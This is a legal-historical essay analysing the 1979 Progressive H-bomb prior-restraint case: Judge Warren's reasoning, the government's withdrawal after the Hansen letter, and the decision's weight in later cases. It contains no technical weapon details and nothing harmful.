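By 26 March Warren had come to think the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide to the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that a country would need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists to build one. But he thought the article might let "a medium size nation" develop one faster by showing it which approaches to avoid.

Warren pointed out that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of nuclear chain reactions, and that nobody had noticed the mistake for about a year. He concluded that missing a simple idea could hold up good scientists, and that the rest might follow easily once they had it. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American success. The defendants had said that other countries would get it eventually, and Warren answered that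 delay could still be valuable. He wrote that Germany had failed to get its V-1 and V-2 weapons working soon enough to affect the outcome of the Second World War.

The French example is fair, because it shows that a missing concept can delay a research program. The number of countries is much weaker evidence, because Warren had just said that a hydrogen bomb required a large industry, and few countries had one they were willing to use for this purpose. DeVolpi and colleagues thought that a program starting from Morland's article would still cost billions of dollars, and that most small countries had no military use for a hydrogen bomb because ordinary atomic bombs were already destructive enough.

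One of the magazine's own witnesses partly supported Warren. Kosta Tsipis, an MIT physicist, said that the article did not contain nearly enough information for another nation to develop and manufacture the weapon, but that it could shorten the time needed. Warren's cautious claim that the article "could" speed up a program is therefore reasonable, though his opinion did not name a country or estimate how much time the article would save. According to one government affidavit, the countries that already had hydrogen bombs had taken between two and nine years to develop them after their first atomic explosion.

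### Did the public need the details?

Knoll and Morland argued that voters needed the article to judge nuclear policy and to see that secrecy did not protect them. Warren found "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate the issue. He also thought publishing them would damage the magazine's campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Warren's wording resembles the federation's brief, where Stone wrote that he knew of no plausible reason why supporters of a nuclear test ban would need the technical details. DeVolpi and colleagues reply that the federation itself relied on advisers with access to such details for its public statements. Most voters would never use the details, but they might depend on independent scientists who could check officials' claims. Gerald Marsh, one of the four Argonne reviewers, later agreed with Warren's general point about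 technical details but thought Morland's article contained only basic concepts.

On appeal, the defendants' lawyers made the more fundamental objection that the First Amendment does not allow a judge to decide what a publisher needs to print to make a political point. This is a strong argument against using "need" as a separate test, because a censor can nearly always suggest a milder version of an article. If the government has already proved a grave harm, a judge can more reasonably ask what the public would lose from a few deletions. Warren used the lack of need partly in this way, to show that the public would lose little from the injunction. But he also gave it as one of his three reasons for applying the Near exception.

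### How Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers

The magazine relied heavily on the Pentagon Papers case, but Warren thought that the two cases differed in three ways.

Warren noted that the Vietnam study described events three to twenty years old. But age alone does not distinguish the cases well, since the basic idea behind the hydrogen bomb was more than 25 years old. His better point was that old military decisions may no longer matter to an enemy, while a design principle stays useful for as long as someone wants to build the weapon.

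Warren then wrote that the Supreme Court had agreed with the lower court that the government had given no cogent reason to fear for national security, beyond some possible embarrassment. This overstates the ruling. In its short unsigned opinion, the Court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a restraint. Justices Stewart and White both expected publication to cause some real harm but still voted against the injunction. So Warren needed to show more than that the Morland article was harmful.

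Warren called the Atomic Energy Act the "most vital" difference, since no comparable statute had supported the government in 1971. This is his strongest distinction, because several justices had stressed the lack of a statute. But it works only if the Act applies to magazines, and Warren dealt with that in one sentence, saying he was "convinced" that the words "communicates, transmits or discloses" included publishing.

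Goodale had argued the opposite by comparing the Act with the Espionage Act, which the government had tried to use against The New York Times in 1971. The trial judge in that case held that "communicate" did not include "publish", partly because Congress had used "publish" in some sections of the Espionage Act and not in others. Justice Douglas agreed. Goodale thought Congress had probably copied the language into the Atomic Energy Act and that it should have the same meaning there.

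The comparison is helpful but not decisive. Goodale admitted that he had not researched the Atomic Energy Act's legislative history, and Justice White had read the Espionage Act differently from Douglas. The Atomic Energy Act also includes the word "discloses", which seems to cover printing a secret in a magazine. Warren's reading is plausible, but he was restricting the press under an ambiguous statute and should have explained why he chose the broader meaning. He also did not explain why he rejected, in this case, the claim that the Act was too vague and covered too much speech.

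### From troop movements to technical information

The statute alone was not enough, because Congress cannot authorize what the First Amendment forbids. Warren therefore turned to the 1931 case *Near v. Minnesota*, which gave wartime troop movements as an example of information the government could stop people from publishing. He wrote that machines and bombs had largely replaced foot soldiers since then, and that a nuclear war could start without warning. He concluded that publishing technical information about the hydrogen bomb was "analogous" to publishing troop movements in wartime.

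The judge had a point that a country with perhaps only minutes to react to an attack cannot wait for a declaration of war before it protects its most dangerous secrets. Even Justice Brennan had been willing to assume in 1971 that a peacetime restraint on publication might sometimes be lawful.

The rest of the analogy is weaker. If a newspaper prints a troopship's sailing time, an enemy submarine already at sea can sink the ship the next day, because the enemy has the weapon and the motive and lacks only the information. A government that read Morland's article would still have to decide to build a hydrogen bomb, assemble the people and materials, solve many problems the article did not address, and test the result. This would take years, even though a nuclear war may start suddenly once a country has the bomb. The government would then have to use or threaten to use the weapon before anyone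 suffered the harm Warren feared most.

### The disparity of risk

Warren admitted that he could not be sure which side was right. He wrote that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the issues. So he compared the two mistakes he could make.

If the judge wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights and the public's right to know. But that harm could be reversed, just as people can overthrow a dictator or repeal a bad law, because a higher court can correct a judge. If he wrongly ruled against the government, the mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He thought the right to life had to come first because people must be alive to use a free press. He called this difference the disparity of risk, and it was the first reason he gave for holding that the Near exception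 applied.

To illustrate the argument, suppose that wrongly stopping an article does 1 unit of harm, that a nuclear catastrophe does 1 million units, and that an injunction would certainly prevent any catastrophe the article might cause. If the probability of that catastrophe is p, the expected harm from publication is p × 1,000,000. The expected harm from an injunction is (1 − p) × 1, because the injunction is a mistake only if publication would have been safe. In the table comparing the two, "surely" in the Stewart test means a probability of at least 95 percent.

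| Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm from publishing | Expected harm from an injunction | Disparity of risk | Stewart test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | about 1 | Publish | Publish |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1 | Restrain | Publish |
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 0.5 | Restrain | Publish |
| 99 in 100 | 990,000 | 0.01 | Restrain | Restrain, if the harm is also direct, immediate and irreparable |

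In this example, the disparity of risk favors an injunction whenever the probability is above roughly one in a million. If the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, one in a billion would be enough. The government could therefore win by describing a terrible outcome and showing that it was barely possible. Stewart's standard has the opposite problem because, read literally, it would allow someone to publish an article with an even chance of causing a nuclear war, and few judges would accept that.

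Warren was right that the size of the harm should count, but his argument sets no minimum probability that the government must prove before a judge compares the harms. He never estimated the probability that the article would lead to a nuclear attack, or even said whether it was more than remote. Without some minimum, the "heavy presumption" against prior restraint has little effect in any case about a catastrophe.

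The example also assumes that only publication can cause a catastrophe, which the defendants denied. Knoll believed that open debate would make the United States safer, and Day thought that the mystery around the bomb let officials continue the arms race unchecked. Suppose, again for illustration, that publishing the article raises the probability of nuclear war by 2 in a million, while suppressing it raises the probability by 3 in a million because voters cannot challenge a dangerous policy. Publishing is then safer, even if the war would be a thousand times worse. Nobody could measure these probabilities, and one magazine article probably would not have affected the arms race much. But it was also uncertain how much the article would help a foreign weapons program, and Warren counted only that danger.

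The judge may also have underestimated the harm an injunction would do. He was right that a higher court could lift it, but the magazine would not get back the months it had lost. Other publishers might avoid the subject if they saw that the government could silence a magazine on disputed evidence. These harms are still tiny compared with a nuclear war, so they matter only if the court first requires a real probability of one.

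### "Could", "accelerate" and "immediate"

Warren claimed that the government had also met the Stewart test, but his findings do not support this very well. He found that the article "could" provide enough information for a medium-sized nation to develop a hydrogen bomb faster, and that it "could materially reduce the time" some countries needed. A few paragraphs later, without explaining the change from "could" to "will", he found that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" by "accelerating the capacity of certain non-thermonuclear nations" to make the weapon.

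The damage can be called "immediate" if it is the loss of secrecy itself. Once the article appears, foreign scientists can read it, and the United States loses some of its head start, which no court can restore. On this view, the damage occurs on the day of publication, even if a bomb takes another ten years. The government needed an argument like this because it could not claim that anyone would explode a hydrogen bomb soon after reading the magazine.

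But this reading makes the requirement too easy to meet. Every useful technical disclosure gives its readers an immediate head start, so "immediate" would no longer exclude anything. Stewart was writing about damage to "our Nation or its people", and helping another country begin a long project is better described as a step towards such damage. Brennan's example of a troop transport already at sea suggests a much shorter chain of events. The findings show that the harm could be enormous, but a possible and delayed harm does not satisfy Stewart's wording.

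Warren also changed Stewart's test. He left out "surely" when he listed its elements in his opinion, and his conclusions of law required only the "likelihood" of direct, immediate and irreparable injury. In a brief to the appeals court, which DeVolpi and colleagues quote, the New York Times Company and other newspapers called this a misquotation that had let the government win with inadequate proof. Warren used "likelihood" again when he summarized his ruling in June 1979, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Likelihood is a normal standard for a preliminary injunction, but Stewart's is stricter, and the magazine was entitled to that standard if Warren was going to claim that the government had met it.

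### What the editors had reason to believe

To show a likely violation of section 2274(b) of the Act, the government also needed evidence that the editors had reason to believe someone would use the data against the United States or for another country's benefit. Knoll and Day had both sworn that they had no reason to believe this.

Warren held that the government had met this requirement, but in his wording the defendants had reason to believe that the data, if published, "would injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation". That describes the effect of publishing the data, whereas the statute is about what someone will do with them. He did not discuss the editors' sworn denials. In the next sentence he returned to whether the information was public, which has little to do with what the editors believed. In effect, he treated the requirement as met once he had found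 the data secret and harmful.

He could have used an argument from the government's complaint. The government said that officials had told the editors in early March that the article contained Restricted Data, and that this warning gave them reason to believe the article would cause injury. "Reason to believe" sounds like an objective standard, so an editor cannot avoid being held to it just by disagreeing with a well-founded warning. Rathjens had also warned the magazine, as had George Stanford, one of the Argonne reviewers, who feared that the article might encourage another country to start research.

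But most of the Argonne reviewers had told the editors that publication would do no harm. The editors therefore had expert opinion on both sides, which did not clearly give them reason to believe that a foreign government "will" use the data. The government's theory would also let officials create the required state of mind by sending a publisher a warning. A publisher who asked the department to check an article, as Day had, would then be in a worse legal position than one who printed it without asking. On appeal the magazine argued that the Act also required proof of bad faith, which would have been very hard to show against editors who had submitted their manuscript voluntarily.

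### Conclusion of Law 5

The most far-reaching sentence in the decision is in the conclusions of law that Warren signed on 28 March. He wrote in Conclusion of Law 5 that, because of the harm the government had shown, "a preliminary injunction would be warranted even in the absence of statutory authorization", and cited Stewart's opinion and *Near*.

Under the theory of inherent power, the executive branch could ask a court to stop a dangerous publication even if Congress had never passed a law about it. Goodale had expected the government to rely on this theory because he thought the Atomic Energy Act did not cover publishing. He also thought the government would then have to show that disaster was nearly certain. Warren accepted the power but required the government to show only that harm was likely.

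Warren's conclusion that an injunction would have been proper even without a statute does not fit well with the rest of his opinion, which called the statute the "most vital" difference from the Pentagon Papers case. If no statute was needed, that difference could not have been vital, and everything would have depended on the harm. White and Marshall had objected in 1971 to an injunction that Congress had not authorized, and Warren did not respond to them. Stewart's opinion gives him somewhat better support, since it discussed the harm that would defeat or justify a restraint without pointing to a particular statute. But Warren had replaced Stewart's "surely" with "likelihood", so he was citing Stewart for a much broader power than Stewart had described.

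Warren did not need Conclusion 5 to decide the case, because he had already held in Conclusion 4 that section 2280 of the Act entitled the government to an injunction. Unlike his statutory ruling, Conclusion 5 is not limited to nuclear information that Congress had chosen to protect. A government could cite it in a dispute over recombinant DNA, the federation's example, or any other technology that it could plausibly connect to a catastrophe.

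## Why did the case end without a ruling on appeal?

The government dropped the case in September 1979, days after an appeals court had heard it, because a newspaper in Madison had printed a letter with similar information. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, then dismissed the appeals without ruling on whether Judge Warren had been right to stop the article. The government's position had been weakening since the spring, when a reporter and a researcher searched libraries for the secret.

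### The library discoveries

Erwin Knoll, the editor of The Progressive, described a reporter's research on hydrogen bombs in a June 1979 talk archived by Minnesota Public Radio. Joe Manning of the Milwaukee Sentinel had spent a week that spring working in public libraries in Milwaukee and in Waukegan, Illinois, where he lived. Knoll said that Manning had no contact with the magazine, which offered the resulting Sentinel article as evidence. The court's order prevented Knoll from telling his audience whether Manning had got anything right.

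Manning's week in the libraries was better evidence than most of the scientists' affidavits on whether the secret could be worked out from open sources, because he had apparently not seen Howard Morland's article. But the public had already learned from the lawsuit that a journalist with little scientific training could find the answer in those sources, which a foreign scientist would not have known a year earlier.

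Dmitri Rotow, the Harvard student who had already found one weapon document in the Los Alamos library, made the more damaging discoveries there while researching the case for the American Civil Liberties Union. One was a 1956 progress report on nuclear weapons that officials had declassified by mistake. Alexander DeVolpi and colleagues call it the "mortal wound" for the government's case. DeVolpi and one of those colleagues, Gerald Marsh, filed affidavits comparing the report with Morland's article. Marsh said the report included everything that was accurate in the article and went well beyond it. The government replied that the article was still valuable because it provided "a tutorial framework" for connecting the report's scattered details with the general accounts in print.

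The government could not say that about a second weapons report, from 1958. In June the Justice Department signed a stipulation, an agreed statement of fact, which Knoll read aloud in his talk. In it, the department accepted that the report revealed all three concepts the government was trying to protect, and that a competent scientist who had read it would gain nothing significant from Morland's article. According to the stipulation, the government had announced the report's declassification in December 1973. Someone removed it from the public stacks in May 1978, and officials reclassified it on 16 May 1979.

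The magazine had asked Warren on 8 May to lift the injunction because of the new evidence, and he refused on 15 June. He held that a mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain. The government argued on appeal that even if some nations had obtained the reports, the Atomic Energy Act still protected the same principles against "universal disclosure".

This makes some sense, because a report on one library's shelves may have had very few readers, while a magazine article about the secret would have had thousands. But Warren mainly feared that a foreign government would use the information, and it would need only one copy. Knoll said that, according to Rotow, the librarian remembered Rotow because he was not a foreigner. This story is second-hand, comes from one side of the lawsuit, and may have been partly a joke, but the government had no way to rule out earlier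 foreign readers.

### The slow appeal

In 1971 the Pentagon Papers case went from the first newspaper story to a Supreme Court ruling within a month. The Progressive waited almost six months for a hearing in the appeals court, partly because of its own lawyers.

In *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court listed the defendants' delays. They waited two weeks after the injunction to file a notice of appeal, and another week to propose a special timetable. Their timetable allowed 89 days for written briefs, so the appeals court could not hear argument until at least ten days after its summer recess began. They then asked for three more weeks. When the appeals court set the hearing for 10 September, they did not object.

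The defendants filed their opening brief on 15 June, 81 days after the injunction and four days before the recess. They did not ask the court to speed up the appeal until then. One appeals judge largely refused on 21 June, so they asked the Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, which orders a lower court to do something the law requires. They argued that anyone under an injunction against protected speech has a right to a prompt appeal.

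On 2 July the justices turned the defendants down, holding that they had given up any right they might have had to a fast appeal. The justices did not accept the effort to persuade Warren in May and June as an excuse for the delay, because the constitutional argument for a quick appeal had been available since March. They added that the faster timetable would have put all the pressure on the government and the appeals court, after the defendants had taken nearly three months over their own brief.

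That is a fair criticism of the lawyers, but the magazine was the one that could not publish. Morland and the editors did not know their lawyers had given up the right to a faster appeal until they heard it from the court. The ruling also left open whether publishers have such a right if they ask for it promptly. The delay probably affected how the case ended. Charles Hansen did not write his letter until late August, so if the Seventh Circuit had heard the appeal in June, it might have ruled before then.

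### Secret filings and security clearances

In March Warren had issued a protective order under which the parties filed sensitive evidence in secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read it, but they could not discuss it with their clients. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. They therefore could not see some of the evidence against them.

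On 26 March the magazine asked Warren to deny the injunction, arguing that the government had interfered with the preparation of its defense. On 19 April the defendants asked him to change the protective order. According to Middle Tennessee State University, the defendants were not allowed to read the classified opinion in which Warren refused to lift the injunction. An appeal depends on finding mistakes in a judge's reasoning, and only the lawyers with clearances could look for them in that opinion.

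The government gave the defense some help. DeVolpi and Marsh needed clearances to advise the defendants on the secret material. DeVolpi and colleagues thank the Energy Department for helping them get the clearances and for arranging secure storage for the documents near their laboratory.

The government also struggled to keep the material secret. In April the four Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to complain about the government's public affidavits. They believed the affidavits had revealed that Morland's description was essentially correct, which no outsider could have established from public sources. They raised the possibility that officials had done this deliberately. After five or six weeks, Glenn's committee sent the letter to the Energy Department for comment, and the department classified it. In June the Daily Californian,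 a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed the letter in defiance of a government order. According to Middle Tennessee State University, seven newspapers published it in all.

The physicists had a good point. By suing over one of several amateur theories about the hydrogen bomb, the government showed anyone comparing them which one was right. It could hardly have avoided this, since it had to persuade a judge that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous. But it could have confined that argument to its secret filings.

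### The argument in Chicago

Three judges heard the appeal in Chicago on 13 or 14 September (DeVolpi and colleagues give both dates). The magazine had gained allies since March, including the American Society of Newspaper Editors, whose board voted unanimously in May to join the appeal. The board took no position on the article, but joined because it thought the government had not met the standard that Justice Stewart set in 1971.

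On appeal, the government no longer relied mainly on the standard of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In a 124-page brief, it argued that Warren had been required to issue the injunction once he found that the article contained Restricted Data. It also claimed that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. If the court had accepted these arguments, the government would not have needed to prove such damage, which had been the weakest part of Warren's decision. A First Amendment exception for technical information could also have covered a great deal of science and engineering. The Chicago Tribune objected in an editorial on 9 September that many of the most important public disputes turn on technical facts.

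The defendants replied that scientific information is protected speech and that the government still had to prove extraordinary harm. They said the government's reading of the Act would create a system of "automatic peacetime censorship". They also argued that the government had to prove the injunction would work. This was a strong point by September, because the injunction restrained one magazine while other people could find and print the same ideas.

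The defendants told the court that the accurate information in the article was already public and that much of the rest was wrong. Both claims could be true, and both were reasons to think that publication would do little harm. But they did not fit well with the magazine's promise to tell its readers the secret of the hydrogen bomb.

### The Hansen letter

Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old Californian computer programmer, studied nuclear weapons in his spare time. He once held a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. The winner would be the first person whose entry the Energy Department classified.

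On 27 August Hansen wrote an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy of Illinois. He included his own bomb design to show how much an amateur could work out without seeing Morland's description. He also accused several prominent scientists of revealing weapons secrets and asked why the government had not prosecuted them. He gave copies of the letter to some newspapers.

The Energy Department classified the letter and obtained a temporary restraining order against the Daily Californian. The Chicago Tribune told the government it planned to print parts of the letter and challenged officials to stop it. But on 16 September the Madison Press Connection, a newspaper in The Progressive's home city, printed the letter first.

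The restraining order had failed because it bound only one of the newspapers with a copy. To keep the letter secret, the government would have had to find and successfully sue every recipient before any of them published it. The Tribune later printed the letter too, before the department had declassified it. DeVolpi and colleagues consider this a technical violation of the Atomic Energy Act, because newspaper publication does not remove information from the Restricted Data category.

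### Dismissal

The government then asked the courts to dismiss its cases against The Progressive and the Daily Californian as moot. A case is moot when a ruling can no longer make a practical difference to the parties, and federal courts do not decide moot cases. The Press Connection had already published what the government regarded as the same information it wanted to keep out of print, so an order against The Progressive could not make that information secret again.

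The Progressive had made a similar request on 22 March, four days before the injunction, when it asked Warren to dismiss the complaint, arguing that the issue was already moot. The government continued the case, even after it signed the stipulation about the 1958 report. In effect, it accepted that publication in a newspaper ended secrecy, but not that availability in a library did.

Knoll, the magazine's editor, said in June that he hoped for a ruling that would discourage the government from trying this again. Courts sometimes decide a case after the dispute is over, if the problem is likely to return and always ends too soon for an appeal. The Supreme Court did so in 1976 in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart*, which concerned an expired order against reporting on a murder case. But here the government no longer wanted the restraint it had asked for, so the judges could easily avoid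 a difficult constitutional question.

The Seventh Circuit did not explain why it dismissed the appeals. Its published entry, dated 1 October 1979 (610 F.2d 819), lists two appeals from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, one against the injunction and one against Warren's refusal to lift it. The entry cites his March opinion and adds only the word "DISMISSED".

The entry does not mention that any order was vacated, but Middle Tennessee State University states that the Seventh Circuit vacated the preliminary injunction, canceling its legal force. Appeals courts usually do this to the order below when a civil case becomes moot. An opinion, which explains the reasons for an order, normally stays in the law reports unless a court withdraws it. Neither account mentions a withdrawal, so the Seventh Circuit most likely vacated only the injunction and left Warren's opinion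 in print.

The magazine was free to publish by the end of September. In *The H-Bomb Case Revisited*, a retrospective published in The Progressive forty years later, Lueders counts six months and nineteen days from the restraining order of 9 March, which gives 28 September. DeVolpi and colleagues call this the longest prior restraint on publication in American history. The litigation did not formally end until 4 September 1980, after the parties had agreed what to do with the sealed material. The government's list of secret filings contained 72 documents.

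### The criminal inquiry

The Justice Department also investigated whether government scientists had leaked secrets. On 20 September 1979 the Chicago Tribune reported that officials suspected scientists from Argonne and Livermore. One source said that parts of Hansen's letter closely resembled the government's secret briefs. DeVolpi and Marsh, who were cleared to read the briefs, looked for the resemblance but couldn't find it. They were not neutral, because they believed that they and their two co-authors were the Argonne suspects. The department never charged anyone with leaking the briefs.

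On 4 September 1980 the department announced that it would not prosecute anyone for alleged violations of the Atomic Energy Act or of the court orders in the two cases. The decision covered the Daily Californian, which had printed the Argonne letter despite an order. As a result, no jury considered whether a newspaper could commit a crime by printing privately produced Restricted Data, or how the Act's reason-to-believe requirement applied to an editor.

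### Why did the government give up?

The official explanation was that Hansen's letter had made the secret public. The timing supports this, since the Press Connection published the letter on 16 September and by 20 September Anthony Lewis had written in The New York Times that the lawsuit was over. A newspaper also reaches far more people than a library report, and the Tribune's challenge made further publication almost certain.

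But the official explanation does not account for the government's behavior in June. By then it had conceded that a 1956 report found on an open shelf revealed all three concepts, and that Morland's article would add nothing significant for a competent scientist. If the aim was to keep foreign weapons programs from learning those concepts, the case for an injunction was already weak. The government had also claimed that the article was valuable because of how it tied public facts together, so it needed to explain why an amateur's letter had removed that value when the 1956 report had not.

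The other explanation is that the government expected to lose. Knoll said in June that Justice Department lawyers were telling the press they would like to be out of the case, but that their client, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger, insisted on continuing. This is modest evidence, because Knoll was the government's opponent and was repeating what he had heard. The government's change of argument also fits this explanation, since lawyers confident of meeting the Stewart test would have had less need to claim that technical information was unprotected.

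The government also risked losing more than this injunction, because the Seventh Circuit could have held that the Act does not cover private ideas, or that the First Amendment forbids such a rule. DeVolpi and colleagues think Hansen's letter gave the government a way to drop the case with its born-secret reading of the Act intact.

The two explanations are compatible. Hansen's letter probably determined when the government withdrew, and the risk of a damaging ruling probably made it glad of the chance. The second point is inferred from the government's conduct, since neither Knoll nor the Argonne physicists took part in its decision. Even if the government feared losing, it might have won. Hydrogen bombs are about the best subject a government could choose for defending a prior restraint, and the three judges issued no ruling that would show what they thought.

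### After publication

The Progressive printed Morland's article in its November 1979 issue. A month later Morland published corrections, using the 1956 report, Hansen's letter and other sources he had come across during the litigation. The lawsuit had therefore helped him improve the article, and it also gave him a much larger audience. Knoll said the government had made hundreds of thousands of people think about nuclear secrecy, far more than the magazine could have reached by itself.

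Morland later said the article contributed to a wave of anti-nuclear activism that helped close Rocky Flats, a weapons plant near Denver. It may have, but the movement had many other causes, and nobody has separated the article's effect from theirs.

The feared rush of countries building hydrogen bombs did not happen. Five countries had the weapon in 1979. The next to claim a test was India in 1998, more than eighteen years after the article appeared. North Korea made similar claims in 2016 and 2017, and experts have disputed some of these claims. In an affidavit for the ACLU, three of the Argonne physicists had said that each of the five existing powers had needed a visible program of test explosions, and that others would too. If they were right, a country that used Morland's article to build a bomb within a few years would probably have been noticed.

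This is good evidence against a large, rapid effect, but much weaker evidence against Warren's claim that the article could help a country develop the weapon faster. A weapons program might have saved a few months in the 1980s or 1990s and kept that secret, or designed a weapon it never tested. Even if investigators found Morland's article in a foreign program's files, they would have trouble measuring its contribution. The program's scientists could also have read Hansen's letter or the 1956 report, which DeVolpi thought would be far more useful to a weapon designer than the article. They could also have learned from the government's affidavits that Morland was on the right track.

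## How much weight does the decision carry today?

No court has to follow Judge Warren's decision. Another judge may find it persuasive, depending on how sound its reasoning is and how well it fits the Supreme Court's decisions since 1979. Some of those decisions would help a government trying to stop a publication, and others would help the publisher.

### What binds an American court

A federal district judge must follow the Supreme Court and the court of appeals for the region. If the Seventh Circuit had published an opinion in the Progressive case, every federal trial judge in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana would have had to apply it. A district judge's ruling settles the dispute between the parties, but the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that it does not bind other judges, even in the same district, or the same judge in a later case.

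Judges in western Wisconsin do not have to follow the decision, although Mark and Scher wrongly suggest that they do by writing that it does not bind courts "beyond the jurisdiction of its original court". Warren's opinion "continues to provide precedent" for classification disputes, as Middle Tennessee State University puts it, only in the loose sense that a judge can read it and agree with it.

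The decision is weaker still because Warren was ruling on a preliminary injunction, and the case never went to trial. He concluded only that publication "would likely constitute a violation" of the Atomic Energy Act. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that judges often make such rulings in a hurry and on incomplete evidence, so their findings do not bind even the same court at trial.

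The way the case ended also affects its weight. When a civil case becomes moot on appeal, courts usually vacate the ruling below. This practice is named after *United States v. Munsingwear* (1950), in which the government sued a clothing company over federal price controls and lost. Its appeal became moot when the controls on the company's goods ended. Because the government had not asked the appeals court to vacate the ruling, the Supreme Court held that the government was bound by it in its related claim for damages. The justices said that vacating the ruling would have left both sides free to argue the issue again.

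A losing party can forfeit this protection, for example by settling the case, as the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994). But The Progressive had not given up its appeal, and the government had abandoned the dispute after winning the injunction, so the magazine had a strong claim to have the order vacated. Whether the Seventh Circuit vacated it makes little difference to later cases, because Warren's opinion is still in the law reports and would not have bound another judge anyway.

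Warren's decision also rested on little precedent. In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, he wrote that as far as he knew, the injunction would be the first of its kind against a publication in American history. He cited four Supreme Court decisions on free speech, but the Court had not upheld an order stopping a publication in any of them. The justices had ruled against the restraint in *Near* and the Pentagon Papers case. *Schenck v. United States* (1919) concerned criminal punishment for leaflets against the draft, and the passage Warren quoted from *Bridges v. California* (1941) came from a dissent.

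### Later cases

Judges have had few occasions to use the decision. Mark and Scher describe the born-secret rule as nearly unchallenged since 1979. They suggest this is because a public trial over leaked secrets can confirm the leak or reveal more, so officials often prefer to discipline the leaker quietly. Even when a leak includes Restricted Data, prosecutors tend to use the Espionage Act. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli agent. Some contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but the government charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Atomic Energy Act.

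The argument about disparity of risk came up again, without attribution to Warren, in the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). The State Department had told Defense Distributed, a nonprofit, to take down files for making guns with 3D printers, because posting them online might count as exporting weapons data without permission. The nonprofit asked for a preliminary injunction so it could publish while the case continued. A district judge refused, and two of the three appeals judges upheld the refusal.

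The majority compared the two possible mistakes, much as Warren had. Wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the organization of its constitutional rights for a time, while wrongly granting it would mean that the files "would remain online essentially forever" and the harm to national security would be permanent. The majority added that even a First Amendment violation "does not necessarily trump" the government's interest in national defense.

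The Fifth Circuit's opinion would probably help a government lawyer more than Warren's, because it binds federal trial judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But the majority held only that the district judge had not abused his discretion in denying Defense Distributed an injunction. It declined to decide whether the files were speech or whether the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. Defense Distributed also had the burden of justifying the injunction, whereas in 1979 that burden was on the government.

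Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the majority had avoided the most important part of the test, whether the organization was likely to win. She pointed out that its supposedly temporary loss had already lasted more than three years. She cited "The H-Bomb Injunction", a 1990 article by the legal scholar L. A. Powe, but not the 1979 decision itself. The majority did not cite the decision either, although it balanced the harms in a very similar way.

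*Cable News Network, Inc. v. Noriega* (1990) was a dispute over a fair trial, not national security. A district judge barred CNN from broadcasting recordings of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, talking to his lawyers before his criminal trial. The judge had not found that the ban was necessary to protect the trial, because CNN would not give him the tapes to check. An appeals court agreed with him, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, objected that the case was "of extraordinary consequence for freedom of the press".

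The Supreme Court does not approve a ruling by declining to review it, so the CNN order is not much stronger as authority than Warren's. But it shows that a restraint on the press can take effect without any justice deciding that it was lawful.

### Deference on national security

The Supreme Court has been more willing to trust the government on security when the government was not trying to stop the press from publishing. Less than a year after Warren's injunction, the Court decided *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, had signed an agreement to let the agency review anything he wrote about the CIA, but he published a book about the fall of South Vietnam without submitting the manuscript. The government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The Court still voted six to three to take away his profits and make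 him submit future writings for review.

The majority treated the agreement as a reasonable way to protect a compelling interest in secrecy, and did not apply strict scrutiny or the Stewart test. James Oakes, a federal appeals judge, complained in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (1982) that the Court had used the agreement to avoid the rule against prior restraint entirely. He feared that in future the government might not even need an agreement, only its own judgment that publication would probably do harm.

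That reading goes too far, because the majority was discussing people who had taken positions of trust in the CIA, and it said that without the agreement the agency would have had to go to court for an injunction. Morland and the editors had never held such positions and had refused to sign secrecy agreements during the lawsuit. *Snepp* would therefore have given Warren little support. It would be more useful against a government scientist who wrote the same article.

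The courts had already enforced such an agreement against Victor Marchetti, another former CIA officer, who wrote a book about the agency in the early 1970s. According to Oakes, the CIA first objected to 339 passages and later reduced the number to 168. The trial judge found proof in only 26 cases that a passage contained information classified while Marchetti worked there. The appeals court ruled that the judge had demanded too much proof, and the publisher left out all 168 passages. These rulings show that a prior restraint can survive an appeal, but the appeals court thought Marchetti had given up his right to publish classified information when he signed the agreement.

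*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is more useful to the government because the plaintiffs had made no promise to keep secrets. Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support" to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist organizations. The Humanitarian Law Project and others wanted to teach two of these groups, one in Turkey and one in Sri Lanka, how to use international law and settle disputes peacefully, and they sued because they feared prosecution. The Court accepted that the law restricted their speech because of its content. It applied a demanding standard that later opinions describe as strict scrutiny, but the government still won by six votes to three.

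Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government did not have to connect every piece of the puzzle before judges gave weight to its conclusions about national security. The justices accepted the government's view that even training for peaceful purposes could free up a group's resources for violence or make the group look more legitimate. As Mark and Scher point out, the government did not have to prove that either group was planning an imminent attack on the United States. Warren had relied on much the same kind of evidence, namely senior officials' judgments about what foreigners might do with help from Americans.

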